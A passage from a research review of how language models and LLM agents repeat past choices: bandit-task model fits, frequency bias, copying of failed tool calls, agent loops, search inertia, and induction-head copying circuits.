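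Every language model had a negative φ in this game, between −2.5 and −10.5, while people had a φ of 0.9. With the published settings, the uncertainty is about 2.2 points for a machine that the player picks every round and rises towards 9.3 for one the player leaves unpicked. For Gemini-2.0-flash without reasoning, with a φ of −6.1, this gives the machine it keeps picking an advantage of about 43 points, four times its repetition bonus. Looking only at ρ would therefore miss most of the link between that model's past choices and its next one. Multiplied by β, this advantage was smaller with reasoning in all five comparisons, falling from 3.5 to 1.9 for Gemini-2.0-flash.

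A negative φ may not show that a language model avoids unfamiliar options. Zhang and colleagues also fitted an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which adds a bonus for arms it has tried less often, and its φ was −10.0. The fit got the sign wrong, probably because the algorithm averages over the whole history while the filter discounts old payoffs. A language model that averages over its whole history could get a negative φ for the same reason.

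### Agreement with a recency rule and win-stay/lose-shift

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared choices with three fixed rules instead of fitting parameters. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people chose between two options for 100 rounds in one of four tasks, and saw both payoffs after each round. The recency rule picks whichever option paid more in the last round. Fictitious play amounts to greedy choice. Win-stay/lose-shift keeps an option only if it has just paid a positive amount.

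The language models received their history either as a growing chat or as a full list repeated in every prompt. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each rule, averaged over the four tasks.

| Player | Recency | Win-stay/lose-shift | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 91 | 76 | 57 |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 82 | 71 | 61 |
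| GPT-4o mini, chat | 78 | 88 | 51 |
| People | 67 | 50 | 65 |

Matching the recency rule is different from perseveration, because the rule does not depend on what the player chose. If a player chooses A, which pays 0, and then sees that B would have paid 9, the recency rule picks B next, while a tendency to repeat favours A.

The recency rule can still produce a lot of repetition. In one task, A always paid 0, while B paid 1 on 90% of rounds and lost 10 on the rest. The rule repeats its last choice on 82% of rounds in that task, because the same option is usually better two rounds in a row. Match rates are also a crude measure of whether a player follows the rule, since a player who always chose B would match it on 90% of rounds.

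After B lost 10, the language models rarely chose it in the next round, but one round later they had almost entirely gone back to it. A perseverating chooser would have stayed with B despite the loss, or stayed with A after moving there. This pattern supports Horowitz and Plonsky's conclusion that the language models rely heavily on the latest outcome.

The match rates for win-stay/lose-shift depend on the task. In one task, exactly one option paid in each round, so the rule always agrees with the recency rule, and both models in the chat format matched the two rules on 100% of rounds. In another, A always paid 0, while B lost 1 on 90% of rounds and paid 10 on the rest. Because 0 does not count as a win, win-stay/lose-shift switches away from A every time and from B nine times in ten. GPT-4o mini in the chat format matched the rule on 92% of rounds, so it must have switched on at least 87%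 of them. The same model matched the rule on only 44% of rounds when every prompt repeated the full list. The highest average in the win-stay/lose-shift column therefore comes partly from a model alternating between options.

Horowitz and Plonsky also published a breakdown for people that is closer to a test of perseveration. It shows how often people chose B after a given payoff from B, split by whether they had just chosen A or B. In the task where B usually lost 1, people chose B after such a loss 52% of the time if they had just chosen it and 15% if they had just chosen A. The rate was higher after choosing B in all eight comparisons across the four tasks. This could reflect perseveration, but it could also reflect stable differences between people, since those who like B are more likely to have just chosen it. Horowitz and Plonsky do not publish this breakdown for the language models.

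### A repetition bias fitted alongside preferences

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used a repetition parameter to help separate a language model's preferences from flaws in its decisions. The preferences they wanted to infer were how much weight the model gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. Their tasks are three social dilemmas, in which a player's own interest can conflict with the group's. In two of them, the player contributes tokens, either to a public good or to avert a shared loss. In the third, it decides how heavily to use a shared resource.

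Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played these games for one to five rounds, picking a number from 0 to 10 each round. The prompt explained the payoffs and the rule their scripted partner followed, so the models did not have to learn the payoffs from experience.

The fitted model includes a repetition bias $b$, which is on the same scale as κ. With eleven equally good actions, a bias of 1 raises the probability of a repeat from 9% to 21%. Abels and colleagues estimate $b$ together with the preferences, a discount on future rounds, the chance of planning only one round ahead, the precision of choice, and a rate of random lapses. They fit each combination of language model, game and persona separately. With 24 personas and a control without one, this gives 225 values of $b$, but the paper reports none.

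It also does not show how much the repetition bias $b$ improves prediction. The full model predicted held-out choices better than three simplified versions that all plan optimally. Two use the persona's intended preferences, one with nearly error-free choice and the other with a fitted precision. The third has fitted preferences and nearly error-free choice. Each version lacks several mechanisms besides $b$, and any of these could account for the difference. Abels and colleagues list ways to switch off discounting, short planning, lapses and imprecise choice, but not the repetition bias.

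The games Abels and colleagues used also make the bias difficult to identify. In the public goods game with a partner who always contributes the same amount, the most profitable contribution is the same in every round, so a player who wants only its own payoff will repeat itself even without a repetition bias. The repeated runs should help, because each language model played 100 of each game's 500 scenarios ten times. A player who contributes 4, 4, 4 in one run and 7, 7, 7 in another is probably copying its first choice, whereas one who mixes 4s and 7s within a run is probably imprecise.

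Leaving out the repetition bias $b$ could distort the inferred preferences, much as it distorts learning rates. Suppose a language model contributes 4 tokens in the first round and repeats that contribution after its partner stops contributing. A fit without $b$ might attribute the later contributions to concern for the partner. Abels and colleagues include the behavioural terms to prevent such errors, but they do not compare the inferred preferences with and without the repetition bias.

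## Does an action's presence in the context make it more likely to be chosen again?

When a language model's own choices produce the history in its context, the option it chose most often is usually also the most rewarding. This makes it hard to separate the effects of reward and repetition by fitting the model's choices. An experimenter can avoid this problem by writing the history, changing one thing in it, and observing the model's next choice.

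### A history with one action repeated

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeating an action in the context makes a model more likely to choose it again. They used Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the task was a bandit with ten coloured buttons. A program pressed buttons at random for 2 to 10 trials. The researchers then repeated the last press in the history 0 to 100 more times and computed the probability that the model gave each button as its next choice. They read these probabilities directly, which seems to leave no room for written reasoning.

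Schmied and colleagues sorted the choices into three classes. The greedy choice is the button with the best reward in the history, the frequent choice is the button that occurs most often, and any other button is "other". If one button was both the best and the most frequent, they counted it as greedy, so every choice in the frequent class is a button that did worse than another in the same history. Suppose green gave a reward of 0.5 on its only press and red gave 0.1 on each of 50 presses. The greedy choice is green, and a language model that picks red is following something other than the rewards. They call this frequency bias.

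Gemma2 2B made the frequent choice 96% of the time, and it became more certain as the number of repetitions increased. Gemma2 27B made the frequent choice 14% of the time, compared with about 10% for choosing at random among ten buttons. It mostly made the greedy choice and became less certain as repetitions increased.

For Gemma2 2B, this is direct evidence of repetition without reward. The repeated button was also the most recent one, so the result doesn't fully separate the effect of recency from that of frequency. But a bonus for the last choice alone would be the same after 5 repetitions as after 95, so the model's growing certainty suggests that the count matters too, as it does in a choice trace. A program made these choices rather than the model, so a record that shows the action many times is enough to produce the bias.

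Schmied and colleagues suggest that frequency bias comes from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of human-written text. They compare it to copycat bias in agents trained to imitate recorded behaviour. Such an agent can score well in training by repeating the previous action, because the same action often occurs several times in a row in the recordings. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the pretraining. It is also incomplete, because Gemma2 27B had the same kind of pretraining and shows little of the bias.

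Further training on rewards helped only in part. Schmied and colleagues had Gemma2 2B play many bandits and reinforced the written reasoning that led to high payoffs. In histories with 0 to 10 repetitions, the share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%, while "other" choices rose from 8% to 35%, which leaves greedy choices rising only from 22% to 30%. The model therefore shifted mostly to buttons that were neither frequent nor best, which could be useful exploration or less consistent choice. With many repetitions, the share of frequent choices stayed high.

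The larger model, Gemma2 27B, also chose greedily when Schmied and colleagues asked it to follow the upper-confidence-bound algorithm. Its written calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, it picked that button in only 21% of cases and the best button it had already tried in 58%. In a published example, the model calculated an average of 0.92 for green over seven presses and 0.49 for blue over four. It worked out that the untried buttons had an infinite score, but chose green again. The model came close to the algorithm's performance when a program made it try every button once at the start. Its usual repetition therefore seems to come from settling too early on a button that has given good rewards, and not from copying its earlier choices.

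### A failed call left in the transcript

An agent that uses software tools writes actions longer than a button's one-word colour, such as a line of code that looks up a contact. A program then runs the action and adds both the action and its result to the context. If the action fails, the context contains the error message and the exact text that caused the error. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how this record affects the probability that the agent writes the same call again.

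The measure is the corrective gain. Let $C$ be the context before the attempt, $a$ the failed call, $o_{\text{err}}$ the error message, and $C \oplus (a, o)$ the context with the call and a message $o$ added:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{err}}))$$

Here $\pi(a \mid C)$ is the probability that the language model writes $a$ word for word. The gain is positive if the record of the failure makes the same call less likely, as the designers of such systems intend, and negative if the record makes it more likely.

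Gumaan then splits the effect in two by replacing the error with a neutral message, $o_{\text{neu}}$, which acknowledges the call without reporting how it went:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neu}})) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}} = \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{err}})) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neu}}))$$

The copying part is the effect of having the call's text in the context, and the meaning part is the further effect of marking the call as failed. They add up to $-G$. A language model that copies but also takes errors into account would have a positive copying part and a negative meaning part, and the sign of the sum would show which is stronger.

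Gumaan tested six small models on simulated office tools. Each failed call was a correct call altered to include a typical mistake, such as a missing argument, so all the models saw the same failed calls. The table gives the gain and its parts in natural-log units, or nats, where a rise of 1 multiplies a probability by about 2.7. The next column shows the failed call's share of the probability among four candidates: the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The last column shows how often the model would reproduce the failed call exactly if it always chose its most probable next token.

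| Model | Gain | Copying part | Meaning part | Share of probability before and after the failure | Exact repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
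| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

On average, the failed call's share rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and exact repeats rose from 0% to 19%. The copying part accounts for 83% of the effect. The meaning part has the wrong sign for all six models, so on these tasks an error message made the failed call slightly more likely than a neutral message did. Gumaan attributes this to error messages often naming the tool and the argument again. For Qwen3 and Llama, the sum of the published parts differs from the total by less than half a nat, presumably because the averages cover slightly different items.

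In a second test, three of the models repaired short Python programs, and the meaning part turned slightly negative. The interpreter's error message pushed the models away from repeating the failed program, but the copying part was many times larger.

Another comparison comes close to testing choice perseveration, the tendency to repeat an action regardless of its outcome. Gumaan replaced the error with a message that the same call had succeeded. Five of the six models were at least as likely to repeat the call after the failure as after the success, and the difference was under 1 nat for all but Qwen2.5.

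### What drives the copying

Gumaan then tested other changes to the record on SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, for which the gain averaged −18.9. Shortening the error message, adding a hint to it, or including an instruction not to repeat a failed call made no clear difference. Recording a different wrong call as the failure lowered the log-probability of the original call by 13.7, so roughly 70% of the effect depends on the exact call. That is a lower bound, because the substitute shared most of its text with the original. Across all six models, replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

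The effect also grows with the number of times the call appears, but by less each time. The first failure had an effect of 18.9 nats, a second identical failure added 3.3, and a third added 0.7. Each step is about a fifth of the one before, as in a choice trace with a rate of 0.8. Such a trace would also lose four-fifths of its strength after one different action, but when Gumaan moved the failure to before the successful calls, the effect shrank by only 0.9 nats. The copying therefore hardly fades, at least over the few calls in these tasks.

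Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B carry out 24 tasks by itself, with up to six steps each, always taking its most probable answer. Of its failed actions, 31% exactly repeated an earlier failure. Replacing each failed call with a description cut this to 16%, although the uncertainty was large, and blocking the exact text of earlier failures cut it to 8%. Neither change raised the share of tasks the model completed.

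Deleting the failure from the context raised the share of repeats to 80%. The context was then the same as before the attempt, so a model that always gives its most probable answer gives the same answer again. An agent can therefore repeat an action because nothing in the context shows that it was already tried, and this doesn't resemble perseveration the way repeating an action because it appears in the context does.

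Gumaan's work is a single-author preprint whose text sometimes disagrees with its tables. For example, Gumaan writes that describing failures raised task success, but the table shows a fall from 42% to 33%. The largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect shrinks as the models grow, from 23.9 to 18.6 to 13.9, which is consistent with the difference between Gemma2 2B and 27B. A line through all six models would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate because leaving out one model at a time moves it between 20 and 79 billion.

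Tool calls also differ greatly from bandit choices. Gumaan estimates the effect at about 1.03 nats per token of the call. If a one-token button label received the same boost, which nobody has tested, the boost would act like a repetition bonus κ of about 1, and a chooser with two equally good arms would repeat its last choice 74% of the time. But the record in a bandit usually contains both labels many times, so both would receive some of the boost. Gumaan attributes the copying to circuits such as induction heads, but did not examine the models' internals.

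### Settling on one of two equal arms

In an ordinary bandit, the history in the context comes from the language model's own choices, so copying past actions is harder to distinguish from greedy choice. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, had Mixtral-8x7B write down a thought and then choose between two buttons on each trial. The payoffs had a standard deviation of 10. In 65 runs with each pair of buttons, the model tended to settle on one button after a few trials, whether the average payoffs were 95 and 105, 99 and 101, or both 100.

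In the last case, a player loses nothing by settling on one of the two equal buttons, though Rahn and colleagues write that a rational agent would keep exploring indefinitely. A greedy chooser would also settle on one, as with Wang and colleagues' equal planets. The pair with averages of 99 and 101 is a better test of judgement, and there the model often settled on the worse button. Comparing one payoff from each button would give the wrong order 44% of the time. These runs show that Mixtral commits too early, but not whether it repeats a choice because of the payoffs it received or because it had pressed that button before.

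Raising the sampling temperature hardly changed this behaviour until the model stopped giving valid answers. In an example run, the wording of the model's written thought gradually determined its choice on trial 4, but on trial 17 the model would have made the same choice whatever the thought contained. This may be why more randomness in the wording had little effect on the action. Rahn and colleagues did get more varied choices by adding a fixed vector, computed from earlier runs, to the model's internal activations.

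### Training on bandits can increase greed

Training a language model on bandits does not necessarily make it explore more. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on five-armed bandits in four ways. In one, the model imitated worked examples of the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, and the other three used reinforcement learning with different reward signals. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model before and after training with two standard algorithms, over 64 games each. The last column shows how often a player never chose the best arm again after trial 50 of a 300-trial game.

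| Player | Greedy choices, first 50 trials | Choices of the best arm, first 50 trials | Abandoned the best arm by trial 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 45.4% | 0% |
| After training, four methods | 78.3–85.4% | 61.1–70.7% | 1.6–7.8% |
| Upper-confidence-bound algorithm | 83.3% | 67.7% | 3.1% |
| Purely greedy algorithm | 90.0% | 65.4% | 25.0% |

The trained models chose greedily far more often and also did better, so a large part of the increase was useful. They abandoned the best arm in one to five of the 64 games, whereas the untrained model never did. In most games, a trained model chose the best arm either nearly always or very rarely.

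One reinforcement-learning method rewarded the model for choosing the same arm as the upper-confidence-bound algorithm. The model learned a similar formula with a different bonus term. The algorithm's bonus for an arm grows with the total number of trials, so the algorithm eventually tries a neglected arm again. The learned bonus depends only on how often the model has played that arm. With the constant that Chen and colleagues use for the algorithm, an arm with two plays has a bonus of 0.70 at trial 50 and 0.84 at trial 300, while the learned bonus stays at 0.37. Under the learned formula, an arm that starts badly can therefore go unplayed for the rest of the game.

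This repetition looks like reward-based choice taken too far. Chen and colleagues' prompt gave a summary instead of the list of trials, so the model could at most have copied its most frequent choice, which is usually also the greedy one. By contrast, Schmied and colleagues' training increased the share of the ten buttons that Gemma2 2B tried by about 12 percentage points. The two results are compatible, since a player can try more arms early on and still choose greedily afterwards. The models also differed before training, as the untrained Qwen model already explored a good deal.

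### When the record leads to alternation

A record of past choices can also make a language model less likely to repeat its last choice. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) studied whether six recent models can choose unpredictably. The main experiment uses matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Each decision began in a new conversation, so the models never saw an earlier choice in this game.

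When the prizes favoured one action, Gemma 4 31B, which reasoned before answering, gave the same answer in all 40 replies to each of 65 prompts, out of 72. Perseveration cannot explain this, because the context contained no past choices. A language model will also look perfectly consistent if it reasons its way to the same answer each time.

In a second task, which had no opponent or payoffs, Foster told each model to choose one named letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise, ten times in a row. The prompt listed the model's earlier choices in one condition but not in the other. Since there was no reward, the difference between the conditions is the effect of listing the earlier choices. All six models reasoned before answering.

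The table shows the results when the stated probability was one-half. The third column gives an upper limit on how often the model would have switched letters without the record, calculated by assuming its answers were independent draws.

| Model | Named letter chosen, no record | Named letter chosen, with record | Highest expected switch rate, no record | Observed switch rate, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
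| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 50% | 38% | 80–99% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 66% | 50% | 45% | 80–99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% | 47% | 80–99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% | 11% | 80–99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% | 47% | 80–99% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 88% | 65% | 21% | 41% |

Foster gives only a range for the switch rates of the first five models. Independent fair choices would switch half the time, so these five models alternated strongly. In the choice model, a switch rate of 80% corresponds to a repetition bonus κ of −1.4, and 99% corresponds to −4.6. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter.

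Foster describes Nemotron as persisting, but this could come mostly from a bias towards the letter named in the instruction. Nemotron chose that letter 8 or 9 times out of 10 in 26 of its 48 sequences, but it favoured the letter even more without the record. It switched on 41% of trials, close to the roughly 45% expected if it had chosen at random on each trial with a 65% probability of picking one letter. If so, the record moved all six models towards switching, and Nemotron the least.

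With unequal probabilities, alternating would miss the target, and the models behaved differently. Haiku, Luna, Gemini and Nemotron nearly always chose the more likely letter, much as they did without the record. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 used the record to match the stated proportions. When the stated probability was one-third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent draws would do so in about 12 of 48. Matching the proportions this way means correcting for how often each letter has already been picked, which is the opposite of frequency bias.

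The alternation is strong evidence that a past action in the context does not always become more likely. GPT-4o mini also alternated in Horowitz and Plonsky's games, but it did so in response to outcomes, which Foster's task does not have. However, Foster asked the models to mix their choices evenly, and a model that interprets this as a request for a balanced sequence will switch on purpose. In a bandit task, the model is instructed to earn as many points as possible, which gives it no reason to balance its choices. The results for Haiku, Luna and Gemini are also based on only 12 sequences per model at each probability.

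Foster's models are also newer and much larger than Gumaan's, and they reason before they answer, while Gumaan scored the next action directly. The two experiments therefore do not establish whether size, reasoning or the instruction to mix explains the change from copying to alternation. Reasoning may play a part, since in the fits by Zhang and colleagues, three of the models that reasoned had small negative repetition bonuses in the four-machine game, where they were not told to mix.

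## Do tool-using agents repeat themselves in longer tasks?

Gumaan's agents repeated failed calls in tasks of at most six steps. Agents also repeat themselves in longer tasks, both exactly and more loosely. In looser repetition, an agent may follow up a search that has found nothing useful, or test a candidate very similar to one it has already tested. Repetition is harder to judge in these tasks than in a bandit, because an action can change the situation and make it sensible to try an earlier action again.

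### Calls that return nothing new

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a repeated tool call as a loop only if it has the same arguments as an earlier call and returns exactly the same result. Their main test is CodeGym, a set of coding problems that an agent solves by calling tools. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited.

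When Qwen3-8B could see its full history, 29.0% of its runs contained a loop. Long histories may not fit in the context, so a program often replaces the older steps with a summary. When the program did this at 4,096 tokens, the share of runs with a loop rose to 57.3%. In 25.2% of runs, the agent repeated a call that its context still contained word for word. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the program had already summarized.

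Many of these loops therefore look like forgetting. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories and deleted the latest call and its result from a copy of each. Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 3.3% of its answers with the record and 48.8% without it. A record of a completed call thus made repetition much less likely, whereas in Gumaan's experiments a record of a failed call made it more likely. At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line description, and 43.3% with no record. The exact text of the call therefore does not seem to cause most of the repetition in this larger model.

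Another experiment comes closest to separating blind repetition from reasonable retries. It compares 150 points where the agent had looped with 80 retry points, where trying the same call again was reasonable because an earlier repeat had returned a different result. The table shows how often the untrained Qwen3-8B made the call under different versions of the context.

| What the context showed about the call | Loop points | Retry points |
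|---|---|---|
| The history before the first call | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same history, with a note that the agent had proposed the call | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same history, with a note giving the call and its result | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| The history just after the first call | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| The full history up to the later decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| The full history without the record of the call | 53.3% | 64.8% |

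With the full history, the agent repeated the call about three times as often when a retry was reasonable as when it was not. A tendency to repeat regardless of outcome would not produce this difference. A repetition bonus or choice trace would make a repeat most likely just after the call, but repeats were least likely then. However, the two groups of points come from different tasks and may differ in other ways. The comparison also does not explain the 16.5%, which could come from copying or from a failure to use the record.

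### Learning from the agent's own loops

Blocking repeated calls did not stop the agent from proposing them. Chen and colleagues added a program that refused to run a repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. In 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already run, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The count includes some sensible retries, because it ignores whether the result would have changed. The number of steps per task barely fell, from 15.00 to 14.71.

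Chen and colleagues then trained the model on its own loops. They paired each looping call in its runs with the first later call that was different and not itself a loop. In the server task, the search for an unvisited server was the bad example, and the later call that marked the server as visited was the good one. Finding these pairs requires only the record of calls and results, not a judgement of whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6% of the 8,000 training pairs came from failed runs.

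The training method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model to prefer the good example to the bad one in the same context. For a context $x$, a good action $y^+$ and a bad action $y^-$, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$ is a constant set to 0.05. The loss falls when the good action gains probability relative to the bad one.

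After training, Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already executed in 13.6% of tasks, and only 6.1% of its runs contained a loop. Most of the change came from making the looping call less likely. Its average log-probability fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the good action fell only from −44.0 to −51.1. Training only on the good actions was much less effective and left loops in 37.7% of runs.

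The trained model also finished sooner, taking 4.67 steps per task instead of 15.00. At 250 points where the untrained agent had looped, the share of answers that ended the task rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. Ending early explains only part of the improvement, because the share of looping calls in steps 5 to 9 also fell from 22.3% to 4.1% in runs that reached those steps.

Training also reduced useful repeats, meaning repeated calls that returned something new, from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps, though useless repeats fell much further, from 24.9% to 2.5%. At the retry points, the trained model made the call 36.1% of the time with the full history, down from 51.7%. It had therefore become less likely to repeat calls in general, but it still distinguished between useless and reasonable repeats.

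### Staying with one's own search

A research agent may stay with a poor search because it made that search itself. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this inertia bias and introduces a benchmark to measure it. Each case contains a question, a search query and Google's results. Three people judged whether the agent should open one of the pages or search again, and the benchmark includes only cases where all three agreed.

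Every language model received each case in two versions. One showed the model making the search and receiving the results, while the other presented the same results as reference material, with no sign that the model had searched. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on 245 cases with irrelevant results, where the model should search again, and 209 with relevant results, where it should open a page.

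| Model | Irrelevant results, own search | Irrelevant results, reference material | Relevant results, own search | Relevant results, reference material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4 | 59.2 | 97.6 | 85.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 31.4 | 62.4 | 98.1 | 96.2 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 66.1 | 87.4 | 97.6 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 25.3 | 100 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3-max | 26.1 | 41.2 | 97.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.8 | 81.6 | 95.2 | 91.9 |

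Presenting the search as the model's own reduced the share of correct decisions on irrelevant results by 14 to 39 percentage points. When a model was right in only one version, the error was in the own-search version in 91.9% of cases. On relevant results, the same bias helped, because opening a page was the right decision.

For some models, the bias resembles a constant increase in the log-odds of opening a page, whatever the quality of the results. Presenting the search as the model's own raised GPT-4.1's log-odds by 1.7 for irrelevant results and 1.9 for relevant ones, and Claude's by 1.3 and 1.5. These estimates assume that every error was either opening a page when the results were irrelevant or not opening one when they were relevant. The increase was smaller for relevant results in Gemini and Qwen3-max, but they made so few errors on these cases that the estimates are rough.

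The benchmark measures commitment to a query, though, and its bonus is not for repeating an action. An agent that repeated its last action would search again, which is the correct decision when the results are irrelevant. Commitment to a query therefore resembles perseveration but favours a different action.

It also isn't certain that ownership causes the effect. The version with reference material omits both the search call and the sign that the model made it. Training may have taught models to open a page after any search call, whoever made it. Qwen3-max wrote the benchmark's queries, yet its gap on irrelevant results was among the smallest. Zhang and colleagues found that 18 surface features of the results, such as their number and length, could not predict when a model's decision changed. This makes those features a less likely explanation but does not test the effect of the search call.

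### Experiments close to earlier ones

An agent choosing scientific experiments can stay close to its past choices without repeating any exactly. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments from seven published datasets. The candidates included combinations of reaction ingredients and variants of a protein. In each of ten rounds, a model chose 3 to 10 candidates and received their known results.

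Akke and colleagues measured how many components of a new candidate, such as its solvent or its temperature, differed from those of the nearest candidate already tested. Models that reasoned stayed closer to past candidates than every statistical method tested except directed evolution, which changes one component of the best candidate so far. Exploration came up in 92% of the models' reasoning texts, but the strength of the stated intention to explore was unrelated to how different their choices were. Instructing the models to consider the whole range of candidates made no difference.

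This closeness could come from a reasoned search around good results or from a pull towards whatever is in the context. Akke and colleagues used another language model to infer the models' beliefs from their reasoning texts, and found that these beliefs moved more after new results than a rational learner's would. This counts against a tendency that ignores outcomes. However, they also cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues (2025) in which other language models did no worse when the record paired candidates with randomly shuffled results. Akke and colleagues suggest that such models may be drawn to the listed candidates whatever results appear beside them, which would be much closer to perseveration.

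To test the role of the record, the researchers removed the list of past candidates from the prompts of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models still had a statistical tool that learned from all the results and ranked new candidates. Without the list, the models sought uncertain candidates about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores by acting on random draws from its current beliefs. The record therefore contributed to the narrow choices. But the test did not change the results while keeping the candidates, so it cannot show whether the models were learning from the results or favouring past candidates regardless of them. The agents also lost a tool option for including or excluding particular components, and some of the wider exploration may come from the tool's rankings.

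Removing the record had mixed effects on performance. It tended to help more on datasets where a method that seeks uncertain candidates had the advantage over directed evolution, which searches locally (a correlation of 0.6). Staying close may therefore help on datasets that reward local search, but the evidence is weak because there were only seven datasets and the correlation's 95% interval runs from −0.25 to 0.96.

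### What repetition costs

In Chen and colleagues' compressed runs, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of the tasks in which it looped and 68% of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Runs with loops were also 10.5 actions longer on average. But a hard task can cause both failure and a long run, and loops are more likely in a long run.

Training that reduces loops gives a better indication of the harm they do. Removing most of Qwen3-8B's loops this way cut its token use by 47% but hardly changed its success rate, which went from 25.1% to 25.9%. Success rose by about 7 percentage points in the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Loops therefore seem to waste effort in all three models and to prevent some successes in the larger ones, although the training may also have improved the models in other ways.

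How much inertia bias harms agents is less clear. Zhang and colleagues examined GPT-4.1's searches on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, and judged that 24.0% led the agent down a wrong path because it did not reject irrelevant results. They then built an agent that judges search results without seeing its own history and checks its final reasoning step by step. It used 33% fewer tokens than the baseline agent. Removing the separate judgement of search results lowered its accuracy from 61.8% to 59.4%, a difference of only four of the 165 questions.

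Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, studied loops in a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which block others. The player has 20 steps to free a target part. In a simulated version, GPT-4o chose which part to move, and the program sometimes reported the opposite of what had happened. They defined a loop as any sequence of at least three actions that occurs at least twice in a trial. Groups of trials with more loops had lower success rates (r = −0.69).

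With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials, and about 80% of trials contained a loop. When 40% of the reports were false, success was about 2.85 times as high and loops were about 26% less common. Beyond 40%, success fell and loops became more common. Zenkri and Brock suggest that accurate reports can sustain a loop because the agent sees the same state again when a part does not move, and that a false report may break the loop.

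The correlation does not show that loops caused the failures, because a trial ends when the player succeeds, and shorter trials leave less time for a sequence to recur. By a rough calculation, a player choosing among the four parts at random would produce a loop in about three-quarters of 20-step trials but only about a fifth of 10-step trials. The definition of a loop also ignores outcomes, so it counts a sensible second attempt after another part has moved as repetition. Randomly changing the reports tests whether actions respond to feedback, but the fall in loops could come from the shorter successful trials as well as from a change in how GPT-4o chose.

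## Do induction heads and related copying circuits produce the repetition?

Gumaan suspected that circuits such as induction heads copy failed tool calls. Other researchers have found these heads in many language models and switched them off to see what changes. Their experiments mostly used lists, patterns and ordinary text, so they provide indirect evidence about repeated choices.

### How an induction head works

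Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. At every position, a head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1 and brings in information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit made of two such heads in different layers. Suppose the text contains token A followed by token B, and A has just appeared again:

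1. In the earlier layer, one head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of B now also carries a trace of A.
2. In the later layer, the induction head looks for positions that carry a trace of the current token, A, and puts most of its weight on B.
3. The induction head copies B to the current position, which makes the model more likely to output B next.

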